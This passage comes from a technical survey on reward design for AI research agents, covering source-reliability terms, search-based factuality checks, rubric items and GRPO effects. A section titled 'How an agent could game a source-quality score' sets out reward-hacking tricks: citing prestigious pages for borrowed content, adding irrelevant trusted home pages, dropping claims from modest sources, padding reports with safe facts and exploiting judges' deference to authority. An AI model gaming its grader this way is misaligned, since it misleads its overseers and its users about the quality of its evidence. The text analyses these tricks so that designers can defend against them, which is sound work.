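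A judge that sees only the text could also easily count MisKnow-Agent's forged pages as separate roots, because their invented publishers differ.

### True claims with only one source

Some true claims can have only one original source. Only the tram operator counts its passengers, so every page that gives the figure of 20,000 a day relies on the operator. A company's accounts, a court's ruling and the results of a new clinical trial also each come from one source. Requiring two independent sources would exclude these claims, however reliable the original document is.

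The agreement formula doesn't justify such a requirement. A single source that is right 98% of the time is better evidence than four independent sources that agree and are each right 70% of the time, since the four together have a 97% chance of being right. It takes five of them to exceed 98%.

In a simulation, Metales and colleagues measured how many true claims are lost by accepting a claim only after it has appeared in two separate groups of copies. This rule accepted 80% of the true claims when 20% of them came from a single source, 50% when half did, and 22% when 80% did. In those runs it still accepted 43% to 46% of the copied lies.

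The rule lets lies through because a single missed copy looks like a second source. If an attacker publishes ten copies and the program has a 92% chance of catching each one, the chance that at least one gets past is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. The rule accepted the same share of copied lies when Metales and colleagues used the measured catch rate. An attacker can therefore raise this chance by publishing more copies.

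Removing copies before a judge sees the evidence loses far fewer true claims, because the judge can still accept a claim from one report. In the same simulation, it reduced phi4's acceptance of true claims by 1.0 point when 20% of them had a single source, and by 2.6 points when 80% did. It also cut phi4's acceptance of copied lies by 27 to 29 points. But phi4 was already a weak judge, accepting only about half of the true claims in the main runs.

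Zhao and colleagues' reward has the same weakness as the two-source rule, since it gives 0.17 to an answer that honestly cites the operator alone. A designer could exempt claims that only a primary source can establish, but the judge would then have to recognize that the operator is the right source for passenger numbers and a content farm is not. The exemption would therefore depend on the judgement of reliability that agreement was meant to replace.

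### Checking claims with a separate search

So far, the agent has supplied all the evidence that the judge sees. A grader can instead run its own searches, as DREAM's factuality measure does. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, built a training reward on a similar method called VeriScore, which searches Google for evidence on each factual claim in a response. The reward is

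F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × R,

where T is the number of claims and F is the number that the search results support. R is 1 if a judge prefers the response to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards accuracy, the second detail and the third relevance, and λ and μ set the weights of the last two.

The table shows why accuracy alone is not enough. Precision is the share of claims that the search results support, and the win rate is how often a judge preferred the trained model's response to the original model's. All figures are averages over six benchmarks.

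| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-3.1-8B) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

The model with the highest precision gave the least helpful responses, because it added true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It called him an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law. A research agent could pad its reports with safe facts in the same way.

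Chen and colleagues chose the version that rewards accuracy and relevance. Its precision was 23.1 points higher than the original model's. Reinforcement learning accounts for about 12 of those points, because training on example responses had already raised precision to 55.9%. Training and evaluation both used VeriScore, though with different models. Without human checks, it's hard to tell how much of the gain is real accuracy and how much is a better fit to VeriScore.

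This kind of check takes a lot of time and compute. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per response. Chen and colleagues cut this to less than five seconds by running many steps at once, but they needed eight copies of a 70-billion-parameter model on 32 high-end graphics processors. The original model's responses contained about 46 claims each. At one search per claim, a DR Tulu training step with 256 reports of that size would need nearly 12,000 searches for grading alone, whereas a citation-support judge needs none.

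Other projects try to reduce the work of checking claims or simplify the reward. *EAVer* (2026) trains one agent to check a whole response, so that it can group related claims and reuse evidence. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a reward that checks a response against retrieved evidence and gives it a yes-or-no score. Such a score could be too coarse for a long report if one bad claim sets it to zero.

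*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses no live search during training and relies on verified facts already stored in the original model. This takes far fewer resources, but it suits research agents poorly because people use them to find information that isn't in the model.

Chen and colleagues' model answers from memory, without searching. Chen and colleagues suggest extending the reward to agents that search, but haven't tested this. The check is more independent for a model that answers from memory, because the evidence comes from outside the model. A research agent has already searched the web, and the grader may find the same pages the agent did.

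In the tram example, a grader that searches for the length could find the content-farm page the agent cited, or a copy of it, and mark 17 km as supported. It may also find the agency's page, but then it has to choose between the two. Suppose the agent's page is right with probability 0.7 and the grader finds support. If the grader's evidence were independent and equally accurate, the probability that the page is right would rise to 0.84. If there is an even chance that the grader's evidence is the same page or a copy, it rises only to 0.75.

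The models may also share weaknesses. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that a model adopts an error from an outside source more readily when it already considers that answer plausible. An agent and a grader built on the same model could therefore both accept an error from the same page.

A designer could make the check more independent by using a different search engine and model family and removing the agent's pages and their copies from the grader's results. But if the operator's report is the only source for the passenger figure, removing it leaves the grader with no support for a true claim. Under Chen and colleagues' formula, that claim still counts towards T, so the agent would score better by leaving it out. Ben Avraham and colleagues' factuality score avoids this penalty by excluding claims that can't be verified, but an agent could then include hard-to-check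 false claims without losing any reward.

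## How should source quality enter the reward, and how can it be gamed?

Suppose each page's reliability score is good enough to use despite the errors described earlier. A designer can add the score to the citation reward as a separate term, multiply each claim's support score by it, or replace it with a rubric item such as "uses the primary source". The designer can also leave the reward unchanged and have the search tool return better pages. These designs differ in how strongly they push an agent towards reliable sources and how easily the agent can earn the extra reward without using those sources.

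### Adding reliability or multiplying by it

The three claims in the tram report have F1 values of 1, 1 and 0.67, which gives a citation reward of 0.93. Suppose the pages cited for the opening year and the passenger numbers have a reliability of 0.9, and the content farm cited for the line's length has a reliability of 0.2. With an added term at a weight of 0.2, the formula becomes

0.8 × citation reward + 0.2 × mean reliability.

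With a multiplier, it becomes

0.6 × mean of (F1 × reliability) + 0.4 × share of cited IDs that resolve.

The table applies both formulas to several versions of the report. Only the treatment of the line's length changes. When a claim cites two pages, its reliability is the average of the two pages' reliabilities.

| Source for the length | Original reward | Added term | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
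| Agency page, full support | 0.933 | 0.927 | 0.880 |
| Content farm, full support | 0.933 | 0.880 | 0.740 |
| Agency document, partial support | 0.867 | 0.873 | 0.820 |
| Content farm plus a trusted home page | 0.933 | 0.903 | 0.810 |
| Length left out of the report | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.850 |

Both designs score the agency's page above the content farm, by 0.047 with the added term and 0.14 with the multiplier. But if the agency's page gives only partial support, the added term puts the content farm slightly ahead, 0.880 to 0.873, and would need a weight above 0.22 to reverse that order. The multiplier still scores the agency's page clearly higher.

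The multiplier is three times as sensitive to reliability as the added term, and so to the grader's mistakes. If the grader rates the agency's page 0.6 instead of 0.9, the report's reward falls by 0.02 with the added term and by 0.06 with the multiplier. A designer could make the added term equally sensitive by raising its weight to 0.6, but support would then count for much less.

A multiplier also needs a rule for sentences without citations. Under DR Tulu's formula, a connecting sentence that needs no citation scores 1, more than a fully supported claim from a page with reliability 0.9. An agent could therefore raise its average by writing more connecting sentences. Leaving those sentences out of the average would remove this incentive.

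### When a small gap matters

In Dr.Credit, citations make up 0.15 of the total reward, so the gaps between the agency's page and the content farm shrink to 0.007 and 0.021. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues have the judge score each rubric item from 0 to 4, so with ten equally weighted items, one point on one item changes the total by 0.0175.

Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the effect of such a gap depends on how much the rest of the reward varies within the group. Suppose four of eight attempts cite the agency and four cite the content farm, and the rubric scores vary for unrelated reasons. The table shows how far ahead the agency attempts are after the division.

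| Standard deviation of the rubric scores | Lead with the added term | Lead with the multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 1.66 |
| 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

If the attempts differ only in their sources, the two designs have the same effect, because GRPO scales any gap to the same size. As the rubric scores spread out, the lead of the better-sourced attempts shrinks, and it shrinks faster with the added term.

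Grading noise alone probably puts most groups in the lower half of the table. *DRACO* (2026), Perplexity's benchmark of 100 research tasks, had a judge grade every report five times. The systems' average scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 points out of 100. If errors on different tasks are independent, the standard deviation for a single report is ten times as large, or 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Real differences in quality add to this variation.

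A small lead can still shape the agent over a long run because unrelated noise averages out. Dr.Credit's training covers 6,400 groups (200 steps with 32 questions each). But a consistent advantage for poorly sourced reports doesn't average out. If reports based on content farms score 0.01 higher on the rubric, perhaps because those pages cover the question more directly, they gain 0.007 in total reward, which cancels the added term.

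One possible way around this is to normalize source quality separately from the rubric scores and then add the two results, as Zhu and colleagues do with the credit for browsing steps and the reward for the report. Source quality would then keep its full strength however much the rubric scores varied. But when all eight attempts in a group cite equally good pages, normalization would turn the grader's random errors into a strong training signal. Ignoring differences below a minimum size would help.

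### Rubric items about sources

A rubric item can name the right source for a particular question, so it doesn't need a general reliability score. Twenty-six specialists, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, helped write the rubrics for DRACO. Each task has 39.3 criteria on average, of which 4.8 are about citing primary sources. One task is to find out who designed three treehouses for an exhibition at Longwood Gardens in 2008 and find a description of the design from that year or earlier. A recent article would be the wrong source even if its publisher had an excellent reputation.

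The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the score is

(sum of the weights of all criteria met) ÷ (sum of the positive weights),

limited to between 0 and 1. Citation criteria carry weights from −150 to +10, and negative weights penalize faults. A severe fault can therefore wipe out the credit for many good citations.

A rubric item such as "uses the primary source" can influence the reward more than a reliability term. If the rubric makes up 0.70 of the total reward, as in Dr.Credit, and this is one of ten equal items, meeting it adds 0.07. With the same 0.70 share but a rubric as long as DRACO's, which has about 35 positive criteria, an item of average weight adds 0.02, about the same as the multiplier's gap.

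The tested systems scored between 42.1% and 64.6% on citation quality, compared with 58.1% to 90.3% on presentation. Perplexity's own agent came first on both, which is a reason for some caution about the ranking, but not about the general level of the scores.

The scores also depend heavily on the judge. Perplexity's best agent scored 70.5% with Gemini 3 Pro as judge, 50.4% with GPT-5.2 and 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Changing the judge can also change the order of the systems, although DRACO describes that order as stable. OpenAI's agent based on o3 beats Claude Opus 4.5 by 5.4 points with Gemini as judge and loses by 9.3 points with Sonnet. GRPO compares attempts graded by the same judge, so a uniformly strict judge does no harm, but one that ranks the attempts differently changes what the agent learns.

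Expert rubrics also take a lot of work. The first draft of a DRACO rubric took 45 to 60 minutes, even with help from a language model, and two or more people then reviewed it. At that rate, drafts for 1,000 training questions would take 750 to 1,000 hours. A language model can write rubrics much faster, but it has to work out for itself which source is primary. An agent can also satisfy a rubric item that asks for the primary source by citing it once, then rely on content farms for the rest.

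Rubric items also raise the question of whether one judge should grade the sources together with everything else. Anthropic tried using several judges for the different parts of its evaluation, but found that a single call with a single prompt was the most consistent and agreed best with people. This suggests keeping the grading together, but Anthropic gives no figures. Its judge also evaluated finished systems, whereas an agent in training has thousands of attempts to discover that a respectable list of sources makes the judge more generous about accuracy.

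### What published training recipes reward

The citation formulas of DR Tulu, DeepRubric and Dr.Credit don't include source reliability, either as an added term or as a multiplier. Zhao and colleagues' reward for independent support comes closer. Its judge receives each document's authority level and publication date, but uses them only in its last check, which can raise the reward from 0.83 to 1.

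Two other projects reward an agent for finding one specific source. *MedCaseAgent* (2026) describes an agent that writes case reports on rare diseases. One of its six reward components is for retrieving the exact source paper, which the code identifies by its DOI, a permanent identifier for publications. The researchers retrained the agent from the same starting point without this component and concluded that it had improved report quality and helped the agent recognize what was new about a case. The exact weights mattered little, as the average score stayed between 70.65 and 71.68 in four versions that kept the component.

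*ATTRICITE* (2026) goes further by basing the whole reward on the choice of source. A four-billion-parameter model reads a passage from a scientific paper, searches for the work the author cited there, and earns a reward only if it selects that work. The search results exclude the paper that contains the passage, because the model could otherwise find the answer in that paper's bibliography.

These rewards are hard to game because they simply compare the agent's document with the right one. But they need an answer key, and an author's choice of citation is only a proxy for reliability. For the tram report, someone would have to specify in advance that the agency's page is the right source for the length.

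The name of one recent method could suggest that it solves the problem. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SOAR*, describe "source-aware" reinforcement learning, but "source" here means either the model's memory or the search results. For each search query, the agent receives three passages from Wikipedia and a list of facts the model has recalled separately, without seeing its earlier reasoning. Before answering, it must declare whether it relies on "internal" or "external" information. The reward, before normalization, is

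correct answer + 0.2 × correct format + 0.1 × match,

where the match is 1 if the answer is consistent with the declared source, and 0 otherwise. An agent that declares "external" and answers 17 km would earn the match component if the content farm's page gives 17 km. It would lose the much larger component for a correct answer, but an open-ended report has no such component.

SOAR does reduce a different fault, answers whose reasoning isn't grounded in the information the agent has. With a three-billion-parameter model, the rate of this fault was 16.1% for an earlier search agent, 6.8% when the two kinds of information were kept apart, and 4.1% when the match reward was also added. When Huang and colleagues replaced the correct evidence with misleading text in 5% of the training examples, the average accuracy of their larger model fell from 44.8% to 42.9%, about half the drop in the other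 methods they tested.

That tests whether training still works when some of the evidence is bad, not whether the agent can recognize bad evidence. The researchers chose questions the model could already answer from memory, so it didn't have to believe the page. They acknowledge that Wikipedia is an unusually clean source and leave deliberate misinformation to future work.

The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* describes one example of the search-tool approach, a curated index. This approach leaves the reward unchanged, so an agent gains nothing by making its sources look more prestigious, but it also has no new incentive to avoid weak pages that still appear in the results.

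### How an agent could game a source-quality score

There seem to be no published cases of an agent learning the tricks below from a source-quality reward, which is unsurprising because so few training recipes include one. Citing a prestigious page for content taken from elsewhere, adding trusted home pages, and dropping claims from less prestigious sources are all possibilities inferred from the reward formulas. Researchers have measured deference to authority in language models, but not as a strategy that an agent learned.

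**Borrowed prestige.** An agent could take the 17 km figure from the content farm and cite the agency for it. If the agency's page plainly contradicts the figure, a good support judge gives no credit. But the agent can put the length in a sentence with several facts that the page does support, such as the route and the opening year. The lenient definition of partial support that Zhu and colleagues use in DeepRubric could cover such a sentence. If it does, the report earns 0.820 with the multiplier, compared with 0.740 for citing the content farm. The report gains because the multiplier favours a good source with partial support, which is otherwise a strength. With the added term, the report earns 0.873 instead of 0.880, so there is no gain.

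A designer can check for this by splitting sentences into single facts before judging support, as Dr.Credit's prompt requires. The code could also search the stored text for the first page that contains "17 km", using the kind of tracing that Xu and colleagues use in STAMP, and compare that page with the cited one. A mismatch matters only if the cited page doesn't contain the figure, since an agent that reads a figure on a blog and then confirms it on an official page should cite the official page.

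**Trusted home pages.** An agent can cite the content farm and add the home page of a government department that says nothing about the tram. The claim still gets full support because the check pools the cited texts, and the average reliability of its sources rises from 0.2 to 0.55. In the first table, this raises the reward by 0.023 with the added term and by 0.07 with the multiplier.

Scores for a whole list of sources are even easier to game. Under the domain score of Ben Avraham and colleagues, a report that cites only a content farm rated 2 gets 0.20. Adding the home pages of three government agencies, each rated 9, would raise this to 0.73. *JADE* (2026), an evaluation method for professional tasks, includes a score that gives the first source full weight, the second half, the third a third, and so on. If a report cites two pages that score 0.2 and one that scores 0.9, moving the best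 page from last place to first would raise the total from 0.33 to 0.58 without changing the evidence.

The remedy is to count a page's reliability only if that page supports the claim on its own. Dr.Credit's judge already checks each cited source individually, so this rule requires no extra checks. The rule also has to apply to pages rather than domains. Jin and colleagues score .edu domains automatically in SourceBench, so moving an unknown page to a university's website would gain about 4 points out of 100.

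**Missing claims.** An agent that leaves out the length earns 0.900 with the added term and 0.850 with the multiplier, in both cases more than if it cited the content farm. This is good when the claim is false, but the formula also discourages true claims that only a less reliable source reports. Suppose the agent has three claims from pages with a reliability of 0.9 and could add a fourth, about how the tram changed a street market, from a local blog with a reliability of 0.4. Even if the blog fully supports the claim, adding it would lower the citation reward by 0.012 with the added term and by 0.06 with the multiplier.

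A rubric item could make up for the loss, but only if its author thought of the street market. A more general approach is to compare each citation with the best page for that claim in the retrieved pool, as CiteEval does, and deduct nothing if the agent cited the best one available. An agent might then avoid searching for better pages, so a designer would also have to check how thoroughly it searched. The simplest check is to include test questions whose answers appear only on modest sites and count how often the reports contain those answers.

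**Deference to authority.** If famous names or scholarly references make the judge more lenient, the agent can get a higher reward by choosing pages that contain them. Unlike the other tricks, this one could raise the support score as well as the reliability score.

### Do judges defer to authority?

Researchers have tested this mostly by adding references to an answer. In *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), a language model invented a plausible book for each test item, with an author, year and page number. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes a more demanding test, in which a model adds one or two fake studies and academic jargon to a wrong answer without changing its claim. The same procedure also makes the correct answer casual and hesitant, so if the judge picks the wrong answer, it is unclear whether the fake studies or the weaker wording of the correct answer caused the mistake.

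Adding references doesn't always improve an answer's score from an LLM judge. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) tested this by appending genuine references from reputable sources to answers. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, did not favor these answers, and it often called the references "unnecessary" and gave that as a reason for a lower score. Using GPT-4 to match the references to each answer did not help either. The researchers still think a bias toward references could be exploited with a precise enough method, and a training run is an efficient way to find one.

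The largest set of measurements covers models that respond to claims, not judges that grade answers. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tested seven models on a total of 220,564 prompts that combined true and false claims with real and fabricated citations. Both kinds of citation raised the hallucination rate compared with no citation. The increase was largest for fabricated citations attached to true claims, at 3 to 22 percentage points. The prestige of the venue and the author's apparent background made almost no difference.

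If the same holds for reward judges, an agent would gain more from choosing pages with references than from choosing famous publishers. But the publisher's standing did matter in the MisKnow-Agent experiments, so the prestige result may not hold for longer documents.

A designer can test whether the publisher's name or the references inside a passage affect the judge's support score. The judge scores the same claim against the same passage three times, once as published, once without the publisher's name, and once without the references. Support depends only on what the passage states about the claim, so the score should stay the same. If it doesn't, the designer can remove the publisher's name before the support check and show it to a separate grader that scores reliability. References are harder to remove, because a claim such as "according to the agency, the line is 14 km long" may depend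 on them.

### Testing a source-quality reward

Designers should test the grader before using it in training. Khurana and colleagues' design suggests varying one thing at a time. A tester can write four versions of a page, pairing each publisher (the agency or the content farm) with each length (14 km or 17 km). The report always repeats the figure on the page, so all four versions should get full marks for citation support. A grader that judges reliability only by publisher will give both agency pages the same high rating, even though one has the false figure. The designer can then see how much of the "reliability" score reflects the publisher's reputation. The tester can also run this test on finished reports by keeping every sentence and replacing only the cited page.

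The next stage is to train agents in a closed collection of pages, where the designer knows which statements are true. The collection should contain false pages, outdated pages with a current counterpart, and facts that appear only on modest sites. Agents must not be able to recognize planted pages by their style or position. Zhao and colleagues match the style of their planted documents to the rest, insert them at random places, renumber the whole pool, and add the same amount of material for every type of test.

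MedCaseAgent's comparison is a good model for the training because it changed only the reward and kept the starting point, data, training budget and evaluation the same. A full test would compare the original reward against the added term, the multiplier, the rubric item and the search-tool fix. Zhu and colleagues' standard GRPO run took about 75 hours on 16 accelerators, so five runs of that size would need roughly 6,000 accelerator-hours, not counting the judges. A judge from a different model family, not used in training, should also score the agents trained with each reward.

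People then need to check a sample of citations by hand, without knowing which reward produced them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in unsuitable citations from 27% to 20%, they would need about 570 citations from each agent, and more if many come from the same reports. Huang and colleagues checked 200 of their judge's decisions and agreed with 98.5% of them. A sample of that size is enough to show that a judge is broadly accurate, but too small to compare two similar agents.

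No single result can show whether the reward worked, because an agent can improve most of them at the expense of another:

| Measure | How to obtain it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Share of the report's claims that are true in the closed collection | Source scores rise, but correctness doesn't |
| Coverage | Share of expected facts in the report, counted separately for modest sites | Correctness rises because the report states less |
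| Source quality | Blind ratings by people | The automatic score rises much faster than the human one |
| Judge cost | Tokens and seconds per report | The grader is too slow to score every attempt |

Judges vary widely in how many tokens they use. Zhao and colleagues' trained judge uses about 2,100 per answer, compared with 13,400 for the most accurate model they tested. At 256 attempts per training step, that is about 0.5 million or 3.4 million tokens per step. Longer reasoning doesn't reliably make a judge more accurate. The accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, fell from 52.9% to 41.6% when it used six times as many tokens. Domain ratings take much less compute because the code can store and reuse them, but they are also the easiest to game.

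Slower grading doesn't necessarily make training slower. Dr.Credit's step-by-step judging takes 23 seconds per attempt instead of 2.4, yet its training run was 15% shorter than the comparison run. The agent learned to finish its research in fewer steps, and much of the grading happened while other attempts were still running. If a source-quality reward led to shorter research, the reason would need checking, because the agent may have become better at finding good pages or may have stopped looking once it had one respectable page to cite.
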